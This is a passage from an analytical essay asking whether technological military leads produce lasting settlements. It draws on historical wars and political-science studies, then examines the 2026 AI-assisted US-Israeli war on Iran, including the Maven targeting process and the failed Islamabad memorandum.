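| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Moderate, mainly in drones | Land around and inside the enclave, later all of it | Armenia's prime minister in 2020, the enclave's leaders in 2023 | Absorbed by Azerbaijan | Ceasefire under three years; takeover three years so far |

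The size of the lead doesn't reliably predict the outcome in the table's last column. The winners in Sudan and Afghanistan had similarly overwhelming advantages in battle but got different results, and the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 settled nothing. Occupation doesn't explain the pattern either. Japan has kept its terms for eight decades after an occupation of less than seven years, while two decades of occupation failed in Afghanistan.

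### Terms that need the loser's help

Britain went to war with China after a Chinese commissioner destroyed British merchants' opium at Canton in 1839. British steamships could tow heavily armed sailing ships up rivers against the wind and current, and Chinese forts and war junks could not stop them. In 1842 a British fleet went up the Yangtze and took the city where the river crossed the Grand Canal, which carried grain towards Beijing. The Chinese court then accepted the Treaty of Nanjing. China ceded Hong Kong Island, paid 21 million silver dollars and opened five ports to British trade.

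Britain could hold Hong Kong with its own navy, but its access to the ports opened by the 1842 treaty depended on Chinese officials, and those at Canton kept foreigners outside the city walls for years. Britain also later wanted more than the treaty had given it, including an ambassador in Beijing and trade in the interior. In October 1856 it took the arrest of a ship's crew at Canton as grounds for a new war, which France joined. China had yielded once and then faced larger demands, which is Schelling's problem of the second mile.

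China's envoys agreed to new terms in 1858, but that agreement did not settle the dispute either. A year later, Chinese troops in the rebuilt forts at the mouth of the river leading to Beijing drove back the British ships that were bringing envoys to ratify the terms, inflicting more than 400 casualties. In 1860 an Anglo-French army took Beijing, burned the emperor's summer palaces and forced China to ratify the terms.

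Iraq's defeat in 1991 also produced terms of both kinds. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. The coalition had stealth aircraft, guided bombs, satellite navigation and tank sights that worked in smoke and darkness. Iraq recognised Kuwait's border in 1994 and has not crossed it since. The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 also required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to satisfy inspectors that it had done so.

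Only Iraqi officials could supply the documents and explanations that the inspectors needed. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 and kept poor records of it, so it later had trouble proving that the weapons were gone. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

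In each of these wars, the same lead in naval or air power produced territorial terms that held and other terms that didn't. The territorial terms required the losing government only to stay away from a place that the winner or its ally was guarding. The others required daily cooperation from officials who resented them, and Schelling thought brute force reaches its limit when the winner needs cooperation.

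### Someone to order the surrender

Japan's surrender is the hardest case for that explanation, because the United States demanded far more cooperation from the Japanese than Britain had demanded from China, and received it.

By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy, American submarines and mines had cut off most of its imports, and bombers had burned more than sixty of its cities. Its leaders still hoped that a bloody defence of the home islands would win better terms, or that the Soviet Union, which was neutral in the Pacific, would mediate. In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, the Allies demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and did not mention the emperor. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war two days later and invaded Manchuria on 9 August, the day the United States dropped the second atomic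 bomb, on Nagasaki.

Historians disagree about which of these shocks mattered most. Sadao Asada argues that the bombs were decisive, partly because they let the army attribute its defeat to science without admitting its own failure. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended the hope of mediation and raised the prospect of a Soviet occupation. The emperor's statements support both views. He spoke of a cruel new bomb in his broadcast to the nation on 15 August, but in his message to the armed forces two days later he gave Soviet entry as a reason and did not mention the bomb. The events came too close together to isolate the effect of the new weapon.

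Japan's leaders still disagreed about surrender terms after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet invasion of Manchuria. The six men who directed the war met on 9 August and learned of the Nagasaki bombing during the meeting. All six wanted to preserve the throne. Three would have surrendered on that condition alone, while the others also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and limit any occupation. The emperor broke the tie in favour of the single condition. The American reply neither granted nor refused it. Under the American terms, the emperor's authority would be subject to the Allied commander, and the Japanese people would eventually choose their form of government.

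The emperor accepted the surrender terms, and more than three million Japanese troops overseas laid down their arms, though many of them were undefeated. A group of officers tried to seize the palace the night before his surrender broadcast, but their seniors refused to join. The United States then kept the emperor on the throne and governed through the existing ministries. Its rivalry with the Soviet Union soon gave it a reason to rebuild Japan as an ally, and Japan prospered under the arrangement. A defeated country that prospers under the terms has less reason to overturn them, so it's impossible to tell how much of the result came from the surrender and how much from what followed.

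In Afghanistan, too, the United States faced enemy leaders who might have ordered their fighters to stop. On 20 September 2001, President George W. Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and close its camps. The Taliban refused. American aircraft, directed by small teams on the ground, helped Afghan militias drive the Taliban out of Kabul by mid-November.

In early December senior Taliban figures met Hamid Karzai, whom a conference in Bonn had just chosen to head an interim government. They offered to give up Kandahar, their last city. By most accounts they asked for an amnesty and for their leader, Mullah Omar, to be allowed to live "in dignity". Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld publicly ruled out any such arrangement for Omar, and the Bonn conference had given the Taliban no place in the new government. Many of their leaders moved to Pakistan and rebuilt the movement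 there.

Nobody knows whether the offer would have held. Omar did not endorse it in public, local commanders might have ignored it, and Pakistan might have supported an insurgency anyway. But the United States could have tested it with little effort, and the quick victory made that seem unnecessary. In February 2020, after eighteen years of war, the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban that promised a full withdrawal. Its terms were far worse for the United States than those offered outside Kandahar.

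The 2003 invasion of Iraq went wrong in a similar way. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, but no Iraqi authority surrendered on the country's behalf. The occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army that May, which left several hundred thousand trained men without pay or orders, and some of them joined the insurgency.

### Results that left no loser to bargain with

A winner can also end a war without a surrender by destroying the losing state. At Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, a British-led army of about 25,800 fought between 35,000 and 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, an Islamic state that had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. The Mahdists advanced over open ground towards machine guns, modern rifles, artillery and gunboats. By the usual estimates, 12,000 of them died, 13,000 were wounded and 5,000 were captured. The British-led army, which included Egyptian and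 allied Sudanese troops, had 47 or 48 dead and 382 wounded.

The Battle of Omdurman in 1898, one of the most lopsided on record, did not end the war in Sudan. The Mahdist ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi ibn Muhammad, escaped to the south-west with a large following and evaded capture for over a year. An Anglo-Egyptian force killed him in November 1899, in a battle in which it lost three men. There was no treaty. Britain and Egypt governed Sudan until 1956 and put down several revolts. The Khalifa had no foreign patron and no safe territory across a border, and Britain was willing to stay as long as necessary.

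Azerbaijan's lead over Armenia in 2020 was much smaller. Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed Armenian air defences, tanks and artillery, but infantry still had to take the mountain town whose capture decided the war. About 2,900 Azerbaijani and 3,800 Armenian soldiers died in 44 days. In November 2020 Russia arranged a ceasefire that returned part of Nagorno-Karabakh and the surrounding districts to Azerbaijan. Under its terms, some 2,000 Russian peacekeepers deployed to the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh.

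That left Azerbaijan, the stronger side, with an unfinished aim and a better position to pursue it. Russia then invaded Ukraine and became less interested in protecting the enclave. Azerbaijan blocked the only road to Armenia from December 2022 and attacked in September 2023, and the enclave's leaders agreed to disarm within about a day. More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled within about a week. The European Parliament called this ethnic cleansing, a charge Azerbaijan denies. Azerbaijan faces no insurgency there because hardly anyone who would have joined one still lives in the enclave.

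Azerbaijan nevertheless wants Armenia to change its constitution, which force has not achieved. The two foreign ministers initialled a peace treaty in Washington on 8 August 2025, but their governments have yet to sign it. Azerbaijan objects to the constitution's preamble, which refers to a declaration that calls for union with Karabakh. PAN.am's *Azerbaijan identifies constitutional reform as final peace obstacle* (2026) quotes a Baku official making this objection. In APA's *Chairman* (2026), the head of Armenia's National Security Council says the treaty could be signed within days of a constitutional change.

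Papachristou's (2026) *Armenia proposes new constitution in step towards peace with Azerbaijan* reports that Armenia published a draft constitution on 23 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Armenia proposes new constitution to remove preamble offending Azerbaijan* reports that the draft leaves out the preamble. Armenian voters must still approve it in a referendum. Baku sees a commitment problem because a later Armenian government could revive the claim Baku objects to. Armenians who vote for the change will have to judge whether Azerbaijan will demand more.

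### The atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it never used them to demand that the Soviet Union leave eastern Europe. Its main proposal, the Baruch Plan of June 1946, would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs once controls were in place, but Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first, and neither side trusted the other enough to act first.

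Soviet policy shows little sign that the American atomic monopoly intimidated Stalin. Communists took full power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift defeated the blockade, and Stalin ended it in May 1949.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, none of them kept assembled, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by invading western Europe. The monopoly was also shorter than Washington expected. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, using a design copied from the Nagasaki bomb with the help of spies.

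Weisiger points out that nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with countries that had no nuclear weapons, and doubts that even a reliable monopoly would let a state win its everyday disputes. The US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 supports this view only up to a point. The United States was a cautious democracy whose leaders hardly tried to exploit the monopoly, so the case doesn't show what a ruthless government could have done with the same lead. The monopoly may also have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe, though the absence of an attack doesn't prove that it did.

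### Wars between unequal sides

People remember these seven cases because they were dramatic, and a different set might lead to a different conclusion. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied 197 wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the power of the other. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. The weak side won or avoided defeat in nearly 30% of these wars, and did so more often over time.

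According to the article, the outcome depends on whether the two sides choose the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy aims at the enemy's armed forces. An indirect strategy aims at the enemy's will, and for the weak side that usually means guerrilla war. The strong side's indirect option is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly against civilians. When both sides choose the same approach, nothing offsets the strong side's power, so it should win quickly. When they choose opposite approaches, the war drags on, and the strong side's public or elite loses patience.

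Strong sides won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but weak sides won 63% of those in which the two used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years rather than 2.7, and they became more common, rising from 6% of wars between strong and weak sides in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22% after 1950.

Barbarism often worked militarily against guerrillas, but Arreguín-Toft warns that it is counterproductive if the aim is long-term political control. French troops used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but the torture turned French opinion against the war and hardened resistance in Algeria. France gave up Algeria within five years.

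Several features of the data limit what they can say about technological leads:

- The appendix lists only 22 wars with opposite approaches, of which the weak side won 14, so a handful of different judgements would change the result.
- Some wars don't fit one label. The article describes four different combinations of strategy in Vietnam and says it classed the war overall as one of opposite approaches, but the appendix codes it as the same approach.
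- The measure of power ignores technology. China had far more people and soldiers than its European enemies, so the Second Opium War and the war with France in 1884–85 count as defeats for the strong side, although the better-armed side won both.
- A victory counts even if it was brief. Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990 appears as a win for Iraq, next to the war that reversed it within months.

Afghanistan also shows the problem with brief victories. The publisher's description of a later book, Arreguín-Toft (2005), presents the American campaign there as a war won in a few months. That was reasonable by the usual standard of who had beaten whom in 2002, but this is the wrong standard for judging what a technological lead settles.

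### Machines and insurgents

Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) uses a measure closer to settlement. It covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and counts a win for the state only if the state destroyed the insurgents' organisation or the war ended without political concessions. Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% after it. The win rate for other states fell from 80% to 33%.

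Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the decline in states' victories over insurgents to the way armies began to fight in 1917. A nineteenth-century army bought or seized its food locally, so its soldiers dealt with villagers constantly and learned who held power, who resented whom and who might be hiding a rifle. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and passes through villages in vehicles. It learns much less, a problem Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation", so it punishes the wrong people and drives them towards the insurgents.

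For the period from 1918 to 2005 they had figures on armoured vehicles for 167 wars. Their statistical model gives these effects with other factors held constant:

| Change | Effect on the state's chance of winning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents have both foreign aid and a sanctuary abroad, instead of neither | −87% | −119% to −52% |
| The state is a foreign occupier | −59% | −86% to −27% |
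| The army is in the most mechanised quarter, instead of the least | −50% | −89% to −7% |

A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so the effect sizes are best read as rough, but their order is still informative. Foreign support and occupation had larger estimated effects than the army's equipment, and Afghanistan had both. National power, broadly measured, helped states defeat insurgents before 1918 but had no clear effect afterwards.

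Lyall and Wilson criticise Arreguín-Toft for pooling guerrilla wars with conventional ones and for not controlling for other influences, such as terrain and type of government. Their own study also has weaknesses, since it measures a country's whole arsenal, not what its army took to the war. Nationalism and mass literacy spread and empires ended in the same decades that armies adopted tanks, and the study controls for these changes only roughly, with a marker for foreign occupation. Mechanisation alone explains very little of the variation in outcomes.

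Later work casts doubt on parts of the mechanism. If mechanised armies can't tell insurgents from bystanders, one would expect them to kill more civilians. *Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl 2023) found no link between mechanisation and civilian deaths in data from 1989 to 2016. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes research that used the rotation of American and British units through Iraq to compare heavier and lighter forces. It concludes that an army's equipment has to be judged together with how the army uses it.

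### Skill in using technology

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, takes the same view of conventional war. He argues that firepower has been so deadly since the First World War that troops who move in the open die, whatever they are armed with. Armies survive by spreading out, using cover, moving in small units while others fire to suppress the enemy, and holding reserves in depth. An army that can do all this is less vulnerable to better weapons, while one that can't suffers more with every improvement in range and accuracy.

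On Biddle's account, the Gulf War of 1991 was so one-sided because a skilled army with advanced weapons met an unskilled one, and either advantage alone would have produced a closer fight. The closest prominent forecast of American casualties was more than double the actual number, and most were over ten times the actual number. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book *Military Power*, notes that the book tests the theory on two battles and the Gulf War, then with statistics and computer simulations, and that the theory does better each time than explanations based on numbers or technology.

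Two campaigns in Sudan are a rough example from before the period Biddle studies. In 1883 the Mahdists wiped out an Egyptian army of about 10,000 that had modern rifles and artillery but poor morale and too little water. Fifteen years later the British commander, Kitchener, defeated them after building a railway across the desert to supply his army and letting the enemy attack across open ground. Weapons had improved between the two campaigns, but by much less than the results had.

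Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, applies the argument to drones and finds that the change they have brought is evolutionary, though others call it revolutionary. That was in August 2023. Scharre (2026) writes that drones and AI are now transforming warfare, and Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* examines whether better sensors alter the theory. If cheap drones can watch every field and tree line, cover protects fewer soldiers. But both armies in Ukraine have responded by spreading out further and digging in, as Biddle would expect competent armies to do.

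In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses a case study of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's plans for AI and its use by troops. Even the state with the best models could therefore fail to use them well, as the Egyptian army did with its modern weapons in 1883.

Biddle's theory concerns the control of territory in battle. It helps explain why the United States won so quickly in 1991, but not why the inspections failed.

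### Which results lasted

The seven cases and the two large studies agree most closely on the importance of outside support. Insurgents with a sanctuary abroad were much harder to beat, and the Taliban had one while the Khalifa did not. The evidence for this factor is the strongest because it comes both from the cases and from a sample that wasn't selected to illustrate it.

Judging by the wars in China and Iraq, the kind of demand also seems to matter. Terms that the loser's officials had to carry out held only where someone with authority ordered them to comply and had a reason to keep doing so. Japan's emperor had a reason because the Americans left him on the throne. Saddam Hussein also stayed in office, but he had less reason to comply because his country was under sanctions, a neighbour was hostile and the American government openly wanted him gone.

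Where no such authority existed, or the winner refused to deal with it, the winner could either govern the population or remove it. Britain governed Sudan at a time when few outsiders objected to empire. Lyall and Wilson's figures suggest that foreign occupiers have found this far harder since 1918. Nagorno-Karabakh showed in 2023 that emptying a territory can still work, which is a reason to fear that a winner with better weapons would choose it.

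Seven cases are too few to work out how much each of the four or more features contributes. The list would be safer for spotting a weak settlement than for predicting a strong one.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

In six of the seven cases, the losing side had no nuclear weapons and no great power that would fight for it to the end. The exception is the Soviet Union, the only rival comparable in size to the leader, and in that case the lead settled nothing. A contest between the United States and China would look more like the Soviet case than like Omdurman, except that both sides already have nuclear arsenals.

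Earlier leads were also harder to copy. The Mahdists could capture machine guns but could not make them or keep them supplied with ammunition for long. Spies helped to copy the atomic bomb, but building the reactors and plants still took years. AI models have been spreading within months. Scharre argues that smaller states and armed groups can now afford drones and AI, so the United States will not have the kind of advantage in them that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. Scharre sees the 2026 war on Iran as the United States' first experience of this. If AI keeps spreading this quickly, a lead in it may resemble Azerbaijan's modest lead more than Britain's in Sudan.

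Other differences between AI and earlier military technology favour the leader. A machine gun has one use, whereas AI might help an occupier gather information about the local population, the task at which technologically advanced armies have been worst. Software could translate every local dialect and sort through millions of phone calls and drone images. It could also leave the occupier less informed, by replacing the remaining soldiers who talk to villagers with machines that watch them. American forces in Afghanistan had drones, intercepted phone calls and large databases of fingerprints and iris scans, and still often could not tell whom to trust. Those tools were much less capable than the ones of 2026, so the failure is only partial evidence about what an occupier with current AI could do.

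The leads in the table also changed little during the fighting. British guns were about as good at Omdurman as at the start of the campaign. An AI lead could widen or vanish between the first battle and the peace talks, and negotiators would be arguing over a balance of power that neither side expected to last a year.

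## What has the AI-assisted war on Iran settled?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, using AI to help choose targets on a larger scale than in any earlier war. By early December there had been a three-month ceasefire, a signed memorandum and several shorter truces, but no settlement. The American lead in AI contributed to a crushing military advantage within a day. Iran has yielded little since then, and the only terms both governments signed held for three weeks.

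### The ceasefire of June 2025

Israel had also attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States then bombed three nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. The ceasefire of 23 June left the future of Iran's nuclear programme unresolved. The United States and Iran resumed talks on 6 February 2026 and were still negotiating when the new attack came three weeks later.

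That ceasefire gave Iran a reason to distrust American offers, and it may also have misled Washington. Iran's retaliation in 2025 was limited. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran deliberately kept stronger measures in reserve while it studied how American and Israeli missile defences worked. If so, Iran did something close to what Slantchev calls feigning weakness. But it is easy to read a plan into events afterwards, and Iran may simply have performed poorly and learned from it.

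### What AI did in the air campaign

The American company Palantir makes the Maven targeting system. Officers had previously logged targets in spreadsheets and sent slides and documents up to their commanders. Jack Shanahan, who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, both describe the newer process, Shanahan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* and Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War*. It works roughly like this:

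1. Maven combines drone footage, intercepted signals and other intelligence from about 170 sources.
2. Image-recognition software detects, classifies and tracks objects.
3. The system ranks possible targets, with help from Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.
4. It produces coordinates, recommends a weapon and drafts a legal justification.
5. A commander approves or rejects the strike.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, put the total at more than 11,000 targets by 28 March. By 6 April, CENTCOM's count was more than 13,000.

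These totals imply about 360 targets a day for the four weeks after the opening day, and about 220 a day after that. Feldstein quotes an estimate that Maven with language models lets American forces hit 5,000 targets a day. If that is even roughly right, the campaign was probably limited by aircraft, munitions and the number of worthwhile targets in Iran, rather than by how many targets Maven could generate.

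Nobody can say how many of the 13,000 targets the United States would have hit without AI. According to Feldstein, generating about 20,000 strikes in the 2003 Iraq war took 2,000 people working around the clock. AI clearly saved staff and time, but the American military carried out more strikes in 2003 without it. Planners had also had years to list Iran's fixed bases and factories, so AI probably mattered more for targets that moved or appeared suddenly. Shanahan also said it is fair to ask how much of Maven's work is AI and how much is ordinary data processing.

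AI also protected American crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, quoted in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, said AI cut the time to get threat warnings to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. In the bargaining model, AI lowered the stronger side's cost of fighting.

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts it at more than 170. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

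### From unconditional surrender to a memorandum

On 6 March President Trump wrote that there would be no deal with Iran except "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER". Two days later Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father as Iran's supreme leader. In late March the United States sent Iran a fifteen-point proposal through Pakistan. Iran rejected it and asked for guarantees against another attack, reparations, and recognition of its sovereignty over the Strait of Hormuz, which it had closed to most shipping. On 1 April *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* (Axios, 2026) observed that the American military had done what it was asked to do, but the administration had not yet explained what winning would look like.

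A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran on 13 April. Trump still extended the ceasefire indefinitely. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed the Islamabad memorandum, which declared the war over and allowed sixty days to negotiate a final deal. The table compares the American demands with the memorandum's terms, using the text in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026).

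| Issue | American demand in March | Memorandum of 17 June | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's government | Unconditional surrender | Neither side interferes in the other's internal affairs | Khamenei's son in power |
| Nuclear programme | An end to it | Iran repeats that it won't build nuclear weapons; dilution is the minimum for its enriched uranium; enrichment left to later talks | No final deal |
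| Missiles | Limits | Not mentioned | No agreed limits |
| Armed groups abroad | Limits on Iran's support | Not mentioned, though allies on both sides must stop fighting | Houthis at war with Saudi-backed forces |
| Strait of Hormuz | Reopening | Iran's "best efforts" at safe passage, free of charge for 60 days | Disputed, with attacks on tankers |
| Sanctions | Relief as part of a deal | All to end on a schedule to be agreed; oil exports allowed at once | Oil licence revoked, blockade back in force |

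The United States also agreed to release frozen Iranian funds, develop a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion with its regional partners, and move its forces away from Iran within 30 days of a final deal.

American demands had fallen far in fifteen weeks, although Iran had found no way to counter American air power. Curlee and Tabatabai consider the terms worse for Washington than the situation before the war. In the bargaining model, a stronger side that keeps winning battles has no reason to ask for less unless it learns that continuing the war will hurt it more than it thought. That seems to have happened here. Washington learned little new about the two air forces from the battles, but the closed strait, the price of oil and the shrinking stock of interceptors hurt it more than it had expected.

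The memorandum was less one-sided than a list of its promises suggests. The largest American concessions, on sanctions and reconstruction, depended on a final deal that never came. The United States immediately ended the blockade and allowed Iran to sell oil, but it could reverse both steps. Iran's main immediate contribution, safe passage for ships, was just as easy to withdraw. This made the memorandum easy to sign, but it also meant neither side lost much by abandoning it.

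Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, judged the campaign by narrower aims and called it a success. He said the mission was to wreck Iran's missiles, drones and navy, and that the industry behind them had shrunk by 90%, according to Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. He did not list the nuclear programme among the aims, although Trump had repeatedly called it a reason for the war. Cooper concedes that Iran could still strike its neighbours on a small or moderate scale, according to Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026). Feldstein cites intelligence reports that Iran had restored 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait by May.

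Both accounts can be true. Bombing sank ships and destroyed factories without Iran's consent, but limits on enrichment and missiles require it. Safe passage through the strait does too, unless the United States is willing to guard it indefinitely.

### How the truces ended

About a week after the signing, Iran struck a ship in the strait and the United States hit back. By 29 June the two sides had agreed to stop, but IANS's *Hormuz truce holds as US, Iran resume talks* (2026) reported that they still disagreed about who had authority over the strait. Iran then hit three more tankers. The United States revoked the oil licence and struck some 90 targets along the Iranian coast in a single night, and on 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire over. Three days later he said the talks would go on anyway (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026).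 The blockade resumed on 14 July.

American forces then bombed the area around the strait almost nightly until 24 July, when Trump ordered a pause. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reported that Cooper had recommended stopping, partly because the designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". Cooper was talking about the strikes near the strait, though O'Connor applies his remark to Iran as a whole. About 20% of the targets for the spring campaign remained, which would be more than 3,000 if the 13,000 that American forces hit were the other 80%.

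So the United States still had targets to bomb in Iran, but no useful ones left where the dispute was. Cooper saw no point in continuing without a return to full-scale war, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had privately warned that a shortage of interceptors could leave American forces and allies exposed.

In early August Trump called off a larger assault, and Iran and Oman discussed routing inbound ships through Iranian waters and outbound ships through Omani waters. Curlee and Tabatabai thought then that the two sides were close to terms both would accept, but the sixty days ran out without a final deal. Later in the year, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*, Trump rejected a ceasefire proposal while Tehran was still expecting an answer.

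On 4 December Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported the same day that Trump thought it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had formed a new government, and saw no need for the United States to return to major combat or make a deal. Two days later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said "There is no trust" (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

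### Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz

Nearly a fifth of the world's oil and gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach*. About 110 ships a day used the strait before the war. Traffic recovered to 49 ships on 7 July, 45% of the normal number and the highest since the war began, then fell to 13, or 12%, after the memorandum collapsed. Curlee and Tabatabai call the strait "a dial, not a switch" because Iran can let more ships through when talks go well and fewer when they don't.

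Iran used cheap drones that were expensive to shoot down. Shanahan said Iran had conceded the conventional fight from the start and relied on thousands of these drones, which apparently had no AI. They flew to preset coordinates. Feldstein puts the price of one of Iran's standard attack drones at $20,000 to $50,000. Defenders usually fire two interceptors at an incoming threat, and a pair of Patriot interceptors costs about $7.4 million, nearly 150 times the price of a $50,000 drone.

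Iran still suffered far more than its enemies. Feldstein cites $270 billion in damage, equal to 57% of Iran's annual output, and at least 1,700 dead, while the United States had spent more than $25 billion by May. Iran's leverage came from the reach of its drones, which hit Gulf refineries and gas plants as well as ships. Oil prices rose, and American voters felt the increase before an election.

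By December that leverage may have weakened. CENTCOM said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. Assuming that half of all ships were outbound before the war, this is roughly half the normal outward traffic if it took five months (about 26 ships a day), or about four-fifths if it took three. But O'Connor, writing in late November, described only a few tankers braving the strait. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and CENTCOM has an interest in reporting a high number.

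Iran is an unusual opponent because its coast runs along the Strait of Hormuz, which is the only sea route for oil out of the Gulf and is 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest. Most weak states have no such chokepoint, and a country without one might have accepted much worse terms after strikes on 13,000 targets. Iran's resistance is therefore poor evidence of how other states would fare against the same air force.

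### Why the fighting has not produced a settlement

Curlee and Tabatabai, who read the war as bargaining with unequal stakes, think the memorandum put off the hardest questions. It included so little about the future of the strait that the United States could call it a path to open passage while Iran called it recognition of Iranian control. Three weeks later the two countries were fighting over control of the strait.

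Their account also gives a large part to allies with the power and the motive to wreck a deal. The political scientist Stephen Stedman used the word "spoiler" for anyone who sees a peace as a threat and uses violence to undermine it. Curlee and Tabatabai apply the idea to each side's own coalition:

- Israeli aircraft struck Beirut hours before the signing of the memorandum, and Trump telephoned the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to make him stop.
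- American officials worried that Israel might kill Iran's negotiators, and warned Tehran.
- Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, fired 147 rockets at Israeli positions in one day. Israel retaliated, and Iran suspended its talks on the strait.
- The Houthis in Yemen, also allied with Iran, struck a Saudi refinery on 9 August, while those talks were making progress.

These allies made a deal harder, but they don't explain the collapse in July. The memorandum survived the attack on Beirut. It broke down over Iranian attacks on tankers and the American response, which the two governments chose themselves. By December Trump was speaking approvingly of new Israeli strikes, so they were hardly undermining American policy.

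Events since August also fit the bargaining account poorly. It holds that fighting brings the two sides' expectations together, but four more months of fighting had not done so. Tehran's bet that Trump would tire first had not worked either. His party lost the elections of 3 November, but a month later he was saying he didn't need a deal. One possible reason is that the war had become bearable, since a blockade and occasional strikes are much cheaper for the United States than the spring campaign was.

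Feldstein puts more weight on how American leaders judged success. He told O'Connor that they had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Targeting systems produce as many good targets as possible, but they don't assess whether hitting more targets will make the enemy give in. His explanation fits the spring, when officials reported the number of strikes and repeatedly declared victory. It fits July less well, because the commander with the best view of the target list advised stopping. It also explains little about Iran's side. Better judgement in Washington might have prevented or shortened the war, but it would not have made Iran accept the March demands.

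Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, offers the simpler explanation that strategic air power failed yet again, this time with AI's help. Pape's work partly supports this, since denial, or bombing to thwart an enemy's military strategy, could achieve little when Iran needed only an occasional hit on a tanker. On this view AI made little difference, because an air campaign without it would have had the same problem.

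Mistrust best explains what happened in December. Iran's enemies had twice attacked it during talks, in June 2025 and February 2026. To address this, both sides pledged in the memorandum not to start another war, but the binding United Nations resolution it planned would come only at the end of the process. A government that doubts such promises will want leverage in case they fail. Chatham House notes that Iran added control of the strait to its red lines during the war, as one would expect from a state that no longer relies on American assurances.

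Mistrust did not stop Iran from signing in June, however, and it was attacking ships within about a week of promising them safe passage. Each government can now point to a promise that the other broke. Ending the standoff would require lifting the blockade and reopening the strait, and one side would have to go first. Iran said in August that the strait would stay shut until the blockade ended.

The explanations differ most in what they imply for policy. More pressure might eventually produce a deal if the two sides are still learning how much each can bear. But if Iran mainly fears another attack after it disarms, more strikes will confirm that fear. The record up to December fits the second explanation better, although a deal in the new year on American terms would count against it.

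### Whether better AI would have helped

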